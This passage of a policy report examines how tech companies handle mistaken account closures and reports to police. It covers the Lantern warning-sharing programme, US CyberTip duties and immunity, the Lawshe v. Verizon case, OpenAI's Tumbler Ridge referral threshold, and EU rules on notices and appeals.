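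When the company reverses the decision, it has to find everything that followed from it, including strikes on other accounts, bans for evasion and entries on the lists that its software uses for matching. In an earlier case, the Oversight Board found that Meta had wrongly added a cartoon to one of these lists and so removed a post that broke no rule. The Board warned that such an error grows if nobody corrects it, because the software keeps removing new copies. If Meta restored only that user's post, the software would still remove the cartoon when the next person shared it.

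### Warnings shared between companies

A mistake can also spread beyond the company that made it. Lantern is a programme through which companies warn one another about suspected child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs it. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies had joined by the end of that year, including three financial institutions. They shared 983,602 warnings, which the programme calls signals:

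| Type of signal | Number shared in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for generative AI | 32,729 |
| Information about accounts | 6,941 |

Companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts as a result. This is a minimum because reporting is voluntary. The figure is more than four times the number of signals about accounts, which suggests that companies found many of the penalised users through a shared link or file, or through their connections to someone else.

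The programme can find abuse that one company would miss. In one case, Meta shared information from an investigation into a man who was producing and distributing CSAM. Block, a payments company, used it to find 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of the material. The payments alone would have been hard to recognise as child exploitation. The police later made several arrests.

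Companies that receive a signal must investigate on their own service before they act. This is the main protection for an innocent user, and it works only if the receiving company looks at its own evidence. If it assumes Meta had grounds, its decision is no more independent than that of a reviewer who has already seen a colleague's answer.

BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on social responsibility, warned in its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* that companies might not explain a penalty based on a signal or offer an appeal against it. They might also be slow to reopen an account or delete a wrong signal. The safeguards BSR recommended included expert review or a checklist for high-risk signals, and time limits on storing personal data.

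Companies removed 44,210 signals from Lantern in 2025, including 453 about accounts. Some removals happened because Lantern now limits how long signals may stay in the system, so the total doesn't show how many signals were wrong. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. If another company discovers that the user is innocent, it can send feedback, but it has to rely on the first company to act. After a removal, the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and the type of signal.

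Suppose one service wrongly closes a parent's account over a medical photo and shares the parent's username, and a games company then closes the parent's account too. If the first service later admits its mistake, deleting the signal will stop new companies from relying on it, but it won't reopen the games account. The first service should send a correction to every company that received the signal, and each should review what it did. The programme would need to keep a record of recipients long enough to do this, which slightly weakens the case for deleting everything at once. Police records are harder to correct because neither company controls them.

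### Compensation

Money can partly make up for what a company can't restore, as back payment would have done for Eldridge, who lost his disability benefits. Courts have sometimes ordered companies to restore posts, but one award for a wrongly restricted account was very small.

In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered Facebook to restore posts it had deleted, because its terms did not guarantee users notice and a chance to respond. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in favour of Danny Mekić, a researcher whose account X had made harder to find after he posted about the EU's plan to scan messages for CSAM. The court awarded him about $2 for the disruption to his paid subscription. Neither case involved a police report or a deleted archive, so they are a poor guide to what someone like Mark could recover.

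The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, but that compensation doesn't come from regulators' fines. If Uber's fine for automated deactivations survives the appeal, the money will go to the state, and drivers who lost income will have to make their own claims. Each claimant must also prove a loss, which is hard for someone like Mark, who lost photographs with no market price.

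Fixed payments would avoid much of this difficulty. A company could promise a set sum for each week that it wrongly kept an account closed, and a larger one if it had deleted the data. The user would only have to show that the company had made a mistake. The company would also have a financial reason to apply the test for permanence honestly, because it would bear part of the loss that now falls on the user.

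## Reporting a user to the authorities

A company can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but it can't call off a police investigation. After it sends a report, other people decide whether to search the user's home, make an arrest or keep a record. Even so, US law gives companies good reasons to send reports they are unsure about.

### Why American companies report when in doubt

Under Section 2258A of Title 18, the federal criminal code, an online service provider must send a CyberTip "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has actual knowledge of facts that indicate an "apparent violation" of the laws on CSAM. NCMEC reviews the report and must forward it to a law enforcement agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider "may" also report violations that seem to be planned or imminent.

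A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to make a required report faces a fine. The maximum for a first offence is $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one, according to PolicyRisk, a website that explains US statutes. The maximums for repeat offences are $1,000,000 and $850,000.

Under section 2258B, the people a provider reports can't sue it over the way it performs its reporting duties. Prosecutors can't charge it over this either, according to the current text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The protection doesn't cover intentional misconduct, "actual malice" (in defamation law, knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is), reckless disregard of a substantial risk of physical injury, or acting for an unrelated purpose. The older Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to disclose what customers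 store or send, but it makes an exception for reports to NCMEC under section 2258A.

Section 2258A requires a company to report CSAM only once it knows about it, and expressly excludes any duty to monitor users or scan their files.

Suppose a company is unsure about a picture. Let p be the chance that it is illegal, F the fine the company expects if it stays silent about an illegal picture, and W what a wrong report costs the company. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

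p × F > (1 − p) × W

Immunity makes W almost zero, so reporting is cheaper even if p is 1%. F is probably far below the maximum fine, because a company that honestly misjudged one picture did not knowingly and willfully fail to report it. That hardly matters while W is close to zero. The arrest of an innocent user costs the company nothing, so it isn't part of the calculation.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies how companies report abuse, makes the same argument without algebra in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit*. Pfefferkorn writes that providers have long been able to report doubtful material and leave NCMEC and the police to sort it out.

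In the first half of 2025, Amazon sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports about material in its AI training data. Bloomberg found in January 2026 that none of the material was AI-generated and that much of it was not CSAM. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company believed it had "over-reported these cases to NCMEC to avoid accidentally missing something". Amazon AI Services accounted for about 5% of all CyberTips in 2025. Its reports do not seem to have harmed individual users, but NCMEC's staff had to process them alongside reports about children in danger.

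### William Lawshe's two pictures

William Lawshe, a Verizon customer in Florida, kept legal pornography featuring adult models in the company's cloud storage. Synchronoss, the contractor that ran the storage, compared customers' files with hash lists and immediately reported matches to NCMEC, without anyone looking at the files. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida describes what he says happened next in *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc*. The court had to assume his account was true because the companies had asked it to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard.

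1. On 29 October 2022, Synchronoss reported a picture that matched a hash NCMEC had labelled "apparent" CSAM.
2. On 25 January 2023, it reported a second picture, which matched a hash with the label "unconfirmed". In this report Synchronoss stated that it had viewed the entire file, that the file was not publicly available, and that it showed a "pre-pubescent" child.
3. NCMEC passed both reports to the police, who obtained a subpoena covering almost all of Lawshe's digital data and arrested him because of the second report.

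According to Lawshe, nobody at Synchronoss had viewed the second picture. It had a public website's watermark, and anyone who glanced at it could tell it showed an adult. Pfefferkorn says Lawshe later got the charges dropped and sued several officials.

He also sued Verizon and Synchronoss for defamation and for disclosing his private files. On 28 February 2025 the court dismissed his claims over the first report but let his claims over the second proceed.

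The difference was in NCMEC's labels. Both sides agreed that "apparent" CSAM means the picture clearly shows a child, so a match with that label triggered the duty to report, even if the label later proved wrong. "Unconfirmed" means that the analysts couldn't readily tell the person's age. The court held that a match with this label alone was not knowledge of an apparent violation, so the second report was voluntary. Since the immunity and the privacy exception both depend on the duty to report, Synchronoss and Verizon had neither. The court added that even if they had been obliged to report the picture, the false statements about it could count as actual malice.

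The companies objected that Congress had meant to protect mistaken reports. The court replied that a mistaken report differs from an unfounded one, which a company sends without knowing enough to justify it.

The court wrote that nothing in section 2258A authorizes reports beyond the mandatory ones. That looks wrong, because the "may" clause authorizes reports of planned or imminent violations. The clause probably would not have helped Verizon, because a stored picture of someone whose age is unclear is not a sign of a future crime.

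Pfefferkorn thinks the ruling was dangerous, though she accepts that wrong reports have no consequences for companies but seriously harm users. Her main objection is that companies send millions of reports a year, many of them automatically, and courts can't examine whether each one had a good enough basis. Plaintiffs would also learn from the distinction between "mistaken" and "unfounded" how to word their complaints. The law doesn't require companies to scan, so those that feared such lawsuits might stop, and would then find less abuse.

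She also doubts that a human reviewer would have saved Lawshe. She asks why the police arrested him if the pictures so obviously showed adults. Her question points to a failure by the police as well, but it doesn't excuse the company, because an officer who reads that someone has viewed the whole file and seen a young child has less reason to look carefully.

The scale objection is strongest against a duty to review every match. The court asked for much less. It accepted automatic reports of "apparent" CSAM and wanted "some level of further investigation" only where a company knew that the age was in doubt. A company without the staff to investigate those cases could still state truthfully that nobody has viewed the file, and leaving out a false statement takes no extra work however many reports it sends.

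The ruling would also have left Lawshe without a remedy for the first report, although he says the picture in it showed an adult too. If he is right, someone had put a legal picture on the list with the more certain label. Synchronoss trusted NCMEC's label, but a long-serving NCMEC employee, whose testimony in another Florida case the court quoted, called a label "an educated and informed impression of what is being depicted" and said that NCMEC relies on the police to make their own assessment.

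The parties settled in January 2026 and jointly asked the court to vacate its order, which it did on 2 February. The order had never bound other courts, and now that it is no longer law, companies again have every reason to believe that section 2258B will protect them. Pfefferkorn found only two earlier lawsuits in which users had challenged such immunity, both unsuccessful, so judges have had few chances to decide how far it goes.

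### When police open a file that nobody at the company has viewed

The false statement that someone had viewed Lawshe's picture also matters in criminal law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant to open private files. It does not restrict private companies. Under the private search doctrine, if a company has already searched something by its own choice, the police may repeat that search without a warrant as long as they learn little that the company had not already found out. Congress doesn't order companies to scan, partly because a court might then treat their scans as government searches.

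Courts disagree about whether a hash match counts as having viewed the user's file. Usually someone at the company once viewed a copy of the same file and added its hash to the list, but nobody opened the user's own copy before the company sent the report.

| Federal appeals court | Case | Did the government need a warrant to open the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit, 2016 | *United States v. Ackerman* | Yes. NCMEC, which the court treated as part of the government, opened an email and four attachments when only one attachment had matched |
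| Fifth Circuit, 2018 | *United States v. Reddick* | No |
| Sixth Circuit, 2020 | *United States v. Miller* | No |
| Ninth Circuit, 2021 | *United States v. Wilson* | Yes |
| Second Circuit, 2024 | *United States v. Maher* | Yes, but prosecutors could still use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith |

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits reasoned that a hash match makes it almost certain what the file is, so an officer who opens it only confirms what the company already knew. In *Wilson*, Google had reported four email attachments with a label for the general kind of image. The Ninth Circuit held that the officer who opened them learned much more from seeing the images than from the label. It also pointed out that Google's employees had viewed other people's copies of the images, not Wilson's. California's state courts had upheld the same search.

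Whether the police need a warrant can therefore depend on whether a company employee viewed the file. In the Ninth Circuit, if a report wrongly indicates that an employee viewed a private file, an officer could open it without the warrant that the court requires.

A warrant gives an innocent person only limited protection, because the judge sees the same report as the police and usually finds a hash match persuasive. The scope of the search may matter more. Opening one picture could have cleared Lawshe in a minute, but the subpoena covered nearly everything he had stored. Police everywhere could first ask for permission to open the reported file, and request the rest of the account only if that file is illegal. They would lose little time if the company had kept a copy of the account.

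### How many reports police can use

Police in Germany publish the clearest figures on what happens to NCMEC's reports. The interior ministry, the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the commissioner for child abuse counted 205,728 reports for 2024 (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The police judged 106,353 of them relevant under German criminal law, so 99,375, or 48%, were not. The share had hardly changed by June 2026, when Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA was receiving more than 500 reports a day and that about half were irrelevant.

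Meister calls these false reports, but a report can describe a picture accurately even when the picture is legal in Germany. German law, for example, doesn't punish teenagers for some sexual pictures that they make by agreement and keep to themselves. The distinction matters little to the users, because strangers have examined their intimate pictures either way. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, objects that these needless reports intrude on the private lives of minors in particular.

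Even a relevant report may not lead to a suspect. Heise's *Sexual abuse* quotes the BKA's president, Holger Münch, as saying that the BKA passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times from the 2024 reports. One case can combine several reports, so this doesn't mean that most of the 106,353 reports went unused. Münch also said that only 75% of leads result in an identified suspect, and argued for making internet providers store connection data for three months.

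The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically once the EU's exemption for scanning private messages lapsed in April 2026. Several large companies carried on scanning, and over the following weeks the number of reports fell only slightly. The police could not link that fall to the lapse.

The ICCL obtained Irish figures for 2020, in which police confirmed only about a fifth of the referrals as CSAM but rejected 11% as not being abuse material. The share of useless reports could therefore be put at about four in five, counting every report that police didn't confirm, or about one in ten, counting only those they rejected.

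In Switzerland, the cantons investigate child abuse and the federal police process NCMEC's reports for them, according to a Swiss government report. Breyer, the campaigner against message scanning, has long cited the Swiss federal police for the claim that 80% of the reports they receive are irrelevant. The figure is several years old, and nobody can compare it with the German one without the underlying categories. A more recent Swiss example concerns a public hotline, not company reports. Kinderschutz Schweiz, a child-protection charity, recorded 4,472 reported web addresses in 2024 and 2,432 in 2025. It attributes the higher 2024 figure mainly to a wave of automated reports, whose content the federal police found was not criminally relevant.

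Irish police kept the user's details from every referral, including the innocent ones. The German and Swiss figures count reports, not people, so they don't show how long police there keep the details of someone they have cleared.

Police can also pass on their own errors. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. One seems to have been a 1988 documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. Apparently nobody at the BKA had checked the videos. The BKA admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked about it.

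### Tumbler Ridge: the report that OpenAI didn't send

A picture of abuse is evidence of a crime that has already happened. When somebody writes about violence, a company has to guess whether they will commit it, and it may report a harmless person or fail to report a dangerous one.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account over violent content. Employees reviewed the account and closed it, but they did not report it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for reporting at the time. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

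Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the killer had been using a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found after the killer's name became public. The company's system for catching banned users had missed it. Closing the first account had therefore not kept the killer off ChatGPT, and it had not alerted anyone who could have intervened.

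Some months before the letter, OpenAI had changed its criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new rules. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

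Two months after the letter, OpenAI described its process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software flags an account, and trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured risk criteria. OpenAI says it notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban, but the appeal comes too late to stop a referral and concerns the account, not what the police have been told.

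British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the government the killer's chat history. OpenAI has also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Without the chats, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers misjudged clear warnings or applied a bad rule correctly.

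### What lower thresholds produce

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or the total for any earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including these details.

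By comparison, OpenAI sent 126,597 CyberTips in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The law requires it to report every apparent violation in child-abuse cases, but OpenAI decides whether to report violent conversations, and it reports very few.

For almost two months, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and other people. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him on 19 June 2026. According to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, officers found a rope with a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances at his home. Investigators believed he meant to act by 20 June. The head of the state's cybercrime police said everything the platform had reported turned out to be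 true.

His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and committed no crime. A judge released him after 54 days with an electronic tag and a ban on contacting his son. Prosecutors had not charged him when the BBC published its report. The referral may well have saved a child's life, or it may have led to a man being jailed over thoughts he would never have acted on. The public evidence doesn't settle which.

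The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. That is a serious gap whatever the man intended, because a chatbot may have asked the question that produced an alarming answer, or suggested a role-play, and either would change what the answer means. The experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the need to examine conversations in full.

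American schools have tried much lower thresholds for reporting. Many of them use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of violence or self-harm. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported on a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who joked about killing Mexicans after friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. The monitoring program, Gaggle, flagged the joke, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother said that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at a school for pupils with disciplinary problems.

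Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so nobody was responsible for first asking whether the girl was joking. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a teachable moment. The Associated Press described another case in which Snapchat's software detected a Florida girl's joke about school shootings in a private post. The company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

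Figures from school districts suggest that such alerts are usually wrong or minor. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials dismissed almost two-thirds as no problem, including more than 200 that came from homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalizations. Some of those children may have been in danger, and school officials credit the software with saving lives, but the number of hospitalizations doesn't show how many were necessary.

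Tumbler Ridge and the Tennessee case can't settle the right threshold for reporting, because people tend to judge each by how it ended. A rough calculation is more useful. Suppose a company has 1,000 users whose messages look as worrying as the Tumbler Ridge killer's did in June 2025, and one of them will attack someone. Reporting all of them means sending the police to 999 people who won't. If officers visit each person, talk for an hour and leave, most people would accept those visits for a chance to prevent a massacre. But if each of the 999 got eight weeks of house arrest, together they would serve about 150 years.

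The acceptable threshold therefore depends on what the police do with a report. A company that lowers its threshold should send doubtful cases to people who can make a welfare visit or offer treatment, where such services exist. It should label those cases as doubtful so that officers don't assume an attack is imminent and respond accordingly.

### The EU's wider duty to report

Article 18 of the DSA covers far more crimes than section 2258A. A hosting service that becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned. This applies whether the crime has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. If the company can't tell which country is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is based, Europol (the EU's police agency), or both.

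This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, because a crime can be likely without being imminent. If the Tumbler Ridge killer had lived in the EU, a company that suspected an attack was coming could not have justified staying silent because it didn't know the date. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting, since lawmakers drafted the DSA with websites, cloud storage and social networks in mind.

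The two laws also treat wrong reports differently. Article 18 contains no immunity like that in section 2258B, so European data protection law still applies to what the company discloses. According to the DSA's preamble, the article gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible crimes. Like the American statute, the DSA imposes no general duty to monitor.

A European company still has an incentive to over-report, because "suspicion" is a low threshold and regulators can fine services that breach the DSA. The article requires the company to provide "all relevant information available". That should include facts in the user's favour, such as the watermark of a public website in a case like Lawshe's, and the chatbot's side of the conversation in the Brazilian farmer's case. The article does not expressly mention either, and it does not require the company to state how sure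 it is.

### What a report should contain

American law leaves most of the contents to the company as well. A CyberTip has to describe the facts behind the apparent violation, while the user's identity, location and history and the images themselves are optional. Police who receive a thin report have to guess how much checking lies behind it. A better report would answer these questions:

| Question | What the company should state |
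|---|---|
| Who or what examined the material? | Software only, or how many people, and whether they opened this user's copy or rely on an earlier review of an identical file |
| Why did the software flag it? | The hash list and the exact label, or the type of classifier and its precision at the threshold used |
| How sure is the company? | Its doubts in plain words, such as "adult or teenager, age unclear" |
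| How did the material get there? | Camera, phone backup, download or message, and any sign that someone else was using the account |
| What surrounds it? | The related messages, including a chatbot's replies, and whether the user shared the file |
| What might explain it innocently? | Anything that points that way, such as messages about a doctor's appointment |
| What has the company not checked? | For instance, that nobody has asked the user for an explanation |

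The first answer should come from the review system's log, so that an automated process can't record a human review that never happened. This alone would have prevented the worst feature of Lawshe's case, and the police would have known whether they might need a warrant.

The precision figure should be for the kind of picture in question, because an overall figure could mislead an officer looking at a medical photo.

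A company shouldn't search an entire account to fill in the form. Where a child may be in immediate danger, it should send the information it has, mark the missing answers as unknown and add them later. Google's supplementary CyberTips could include evidence that points to innocence as well as signs of further abuse.

### Taking a wrong report back

Section 2258A sets out how to send a report but contains no procedure for withdrawing one. If a company discovers a mistake, for example after an appeal, it may reopen the account while the police file remains unchanged.

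EU law comes closer, because its rules could carry a correction from a company to the police and on to other forces. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a company that corrects or erases someone's personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EU's directive on data protection in policing requires an authority that has passed on incorrect data to notify the recipient without delay, and the recipient must then correct or erase the data or restrict their use. It is hard to get someone to admit that the data were wrong, because the police may regard a report as an accurate record of what the company once suspected.

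A workable procedure would start with a correction that carries the original report's number and states whether the error concerned the picture, the age, the account's owner or the meaning of a message. NCMEC would send it to every agency that received the original, and each agency would confirm that it had updated its file. If a hash was wrong, NCMEC would also have to remove or relabel it and tell the companies that use the list. The company that made the report would then give the user a copy of the correction to show to an employer, a family court or another platform.

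The company needs the evidence to do this. According to PolicyRisk, a CyberTip counts as a request to preserve the reported content for one year, and companies may keep it longer. The request doesn't necessarily cover the rest of the account, which may contain the innocent explanation. This is another reason to keep a closed account's data until the police have finished.

Congress could encourage corrections without allowing a lawsuit over every mistaken report. It could keep the immunity for honest errors but withdraw it from a company that learns a report was wrong and doesn't correct it within, say, 30 days. This would largely answer Pfefferkorn's objection about scale, because courts would have to examine only reports that the company knew were wrong. The rule might make companies reluctant to admit mistakes on appeal, so a police decision that the material was legal should also start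 the 30-day period.

The police would need a corresponding rule. They may have to keep some record of a withdrawn report, for example to answer a complaint about their own conduct. That record should show that the company withdrew the report and why, and officers looking for suspects should not be able to find it by searching for the person's name.

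## Notice, reasons and appeal inside the company

A company can correct a wrong police report only after it learns of the mistake, often from the user. Mark's case showed that an appeal can work only if the user knows the whole accusation and can respond to it before someone who can change the decision.

### What a notice must say

Article 17 of the DSA gives people a right to "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when a hosting service removes their content or suspends or closes their account over something they posted or stored. The adopted text, in the version of the Council of the EU (2022), requires the statement to include at least:

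- the penalty and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it covers;
- the facts behind the decision, including whether someone complained or the company found the material itself;
- whether software detected the material or helped to make the decision;
- the law or company rule in question, and why the material breaks it;
- how to challenge the decision inside the company, before an outside body or in court.

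The statement of reasons is due by the day the penalty starts. It must also be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively, which is the most useful requirement for someone wrongly accused. If the statement only cites "child sexual exploitation", a parent with thousands of family photos knows which rule was applied but has to guess which photo led to the penalty. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint about YouTube that a statement must fit the specific case and identify which aspect of the content is in dispute.

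A company can't send a suspected abuse image back to the user, but it can describe it. Mark would have known what he had to explain if the company had described "a photo that your phone backed up on Friday night, and a video from last August". The company should also state what the user did with the item, because Meta's rules have allowed it since July 2025 to close accounts over a like or a save (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*). Without that detail, someone accused over a like could search their own posts for days and find nothing.

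The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision on a closed Instagram account included principles for the whole industry. The Board wants notices to be in a language the user understands and to state the rule, the penalty, the ways to appeal, the role of software and any government request. Its list does not expressly require the company to identify the post, which is surprising because many people who wrote to the Board said they could not work out what they had done.

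The Board goes further than the DSA on users' access to their records. It wants users to have a page showing their past violations, current status and pending appeals, which they can download and still open after the company has locked them out. Otherwise the notice may be inside the closed account. Article 17 applies only if the company has the user's contact details, and a Gmail user's main address may be the one Google has just closed. Companies could avoid this problem by asking for a second address when people sign up.

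According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, hosting services include cloud services, so the right to reasons in Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers private storage as well as social networks. The right to an internal appeal, in Article 20, covers only online platforms, and small companies are mostly exempt. An EU parent who lost an account over a private photo backup would therefore have a right to reasons under the DSA, but apparently no right to appeal to the company.

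### When a company may delay the notice

An offender who learns why an account was closed may wipe other devices before the police arrive. The DSA addresses this risk mainly when a court or authority has ordered the company to remove content or hand over a user's data. The company must tell the user about the order, but the authority can postpone this notice. Article 17 has no similar exception for a company that closes an account on its own initiative.

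Secrecy is also less useful once the account is frozen, because users who can't log in know that something has happened. A guilty user can guess the reason far more easily than an innocent one, so withholding it mainly hurts the innocent, unless the company freezes so many accounts for harmless reasons that an offender wouldn't suspect anything.

Article 17 does not require a notice to say whether the company has reported the user to the police, which is more sensitive information. If a company told only the users it had not reported, the others could infer that they had been reported. Mark had to wait ten months to learn of the report about him. It would be better to tell every reported user after a fixed period, say 90 days, unless the police gave a reason for waiting longer.

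### The German rule: hear the user before blocking the account

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further than the DSA in two rulings in July 2021. Facebook had deleted posts hostile to migrants and temporarily blocked the people who wrote them (Etteldorf, 2021, *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*). The court accepted that Facebook could forbid speech that the criminal law allows, but held that Facebook's terms were unfair to users, and so invalid, because they did not promise a proper procedure.

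After deleting a post, the company must promptly tell the user, give the reason, consider any reply and decide again. It must do all this before blocking an account. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2022), the German parliament's research service, also quote the court's rule that companies must not irretrievably delete the content before the user has had a chance to respond.

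The court treated a block as much more serious than a deletion because it stops the user from saying anything. It also saw no need to rush, since a block punishes a past violation and prevents future ones but doesn't remove the offending post. A company may block a user before hearing them only in narrow exceptions that its terms define, and must then hear them without delay.

The argument about haste is convincing for insults but much weaker for grooming, where the offender uses the account to reach the child. A company could reasonably list suspected grooming among its exceptions. The user would then have a right to a hearing straight after the freeze, as the *Mathews* test also suggested for a closed email account.

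In a case that began less than five months later, Facebook did not follow the rulings. Filmwerkstatt Düsseldorf, a non-profit film association, advertised its events on a Facebook page with about 4,000 followers. On 15 December 2021 Facebook took the page offline and told the association, in an automatic email, only that it had broken the Community Standards. The association had recently uploaded a still of Indigenous people in traditional dress from *Embrace of the Serpent*, an Oscar-nominated film that the German ratings body had cleared for ages 12 and up.

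The email gave the association 30 days to ask for a review, and it asked the same day. For weeks Facebook's site listed the review as under way, but in mid-January it showed a message that too much time had passed for another review. The association wrote emails and letters, hired lawyers and sued in February 2023. Meta restored the page that May, more than 17 months after taking it down. It told the court that it had removed 17 posts under its rule against child nudity, that it could no longer find out what they had shown, and that it could not rule out a mistake.

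In April 2025 the Oberlandesgericht Düsseldorf (2025), the regional appeal court, ruled for the association. It held that Meta had abused Facebook's dominant market position by blocking the page without giving reasons or a hearing beforehand or promptly afterwards. Meta may not block the page that way again and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also had to pay €627.13 in legal fees from before the lawsuit. Meta argued that it had since changed its terms, but the court was not reassured, because Meta had already ignored a ruling against it.

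Without the 17 posts, neither Meta nor the court could tell whether the removals were a mistake. This is another reason to keep the evidence until every challenge is over.

### What an appeal must allow

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after telling the user about a decision. If a complaint shows that the material broke no rule, or that the user's conduct did not justify the penalty, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must give reasons for the outcome either way. Russo's explanation that he had downloaded a research dataset is the kind of information about conduct that could support such a complaint, although Article 20 probably does not cover private cloud storage.

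Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and companies may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". This does not clearly guarantee that a person will read each complaint. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the rule seems to let people supervise the system at a higher level, and notes that reading every complaint could take an enormous amount of labour. Under that interpretation, a company could let software reject thousands of complaints while a manager checked a sample.

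That reading fits the word "supervision", but it would make the safeguard very weak for someone accused of child abuse. The appeal is often the first time the company hears the user's explanation, and a manager who checks one decision in a hundred will not see most of those explanations. A company could address both concerns by using software to sort complaints but having a person decide every one about a closed account.

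The Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard for content moderation, call for a timely appeal to a person who took no part in the original decision. Civil society groups and academics published the first version in 2018 and revised it in 2020 and 2021 after consulting more than 50 organisations and individuals. According to the consultation report, respondents also asked for faster appeals in urgent cases, reviewers who understand the user's culture, and clear explanations of the result.

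The Oversight Board objects to appeals that run the same case through the same automated process. If neither the software nor the file has changed, the appeal will normally repeat the original decision, even if it was wrong. The Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, perhaps with labels such as "it's satire" that point to an exception in the rules. For closures after a single violation, labels such as "medical photo" or "someone else used my account" would be more useful. The Board would give priority to human review in "edge cases" but doesn't say how a company should recognise them. A classifier that scores an innocent medical photo as near-certain abuse may not flag it as an edge case.

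| Standard | Status | Can the user reply? | Who decides? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20 | EU law for online platforms | Yes | Qualified staff supervise; software can't decide alone | "Timely", with no fixed limit |
| German rulings of 2021 | German contract law | Yes, and the company must then decide again | The company | Before an account block, with narrow exceptions |
| Santa Clara Principles | Voluntary | Yes | A person who took no part in the first decision | Timely |
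| Oversight Board, 2026 | Guidance to the industry | Yes, in writing | Not the same automated process; people first in edge cases | No fixed limit |

None of the four sets a deadline in days. A company could set its own based on the harm, such as three days for a frozen email account and two weeks for a removed post. If it missed the deadline, it could restore part of the service, for example by letting the user read incoming mail.

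Companies should reopen a case whenever new evidence arrives, because the six-month minimum in Article 20 would have run out before Mark received his police letter. The woman who lost her Instagram and Threads accounts over copyright complaints told the Board that the rights holder had later formally withdrawn the complaints. She sent Meta the withdrawal notices, but her accounts stayed closed, and it seemed to her that Meta allowed only one appeal even when the facts had changed.

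### Do explanations and appeals change what users do?

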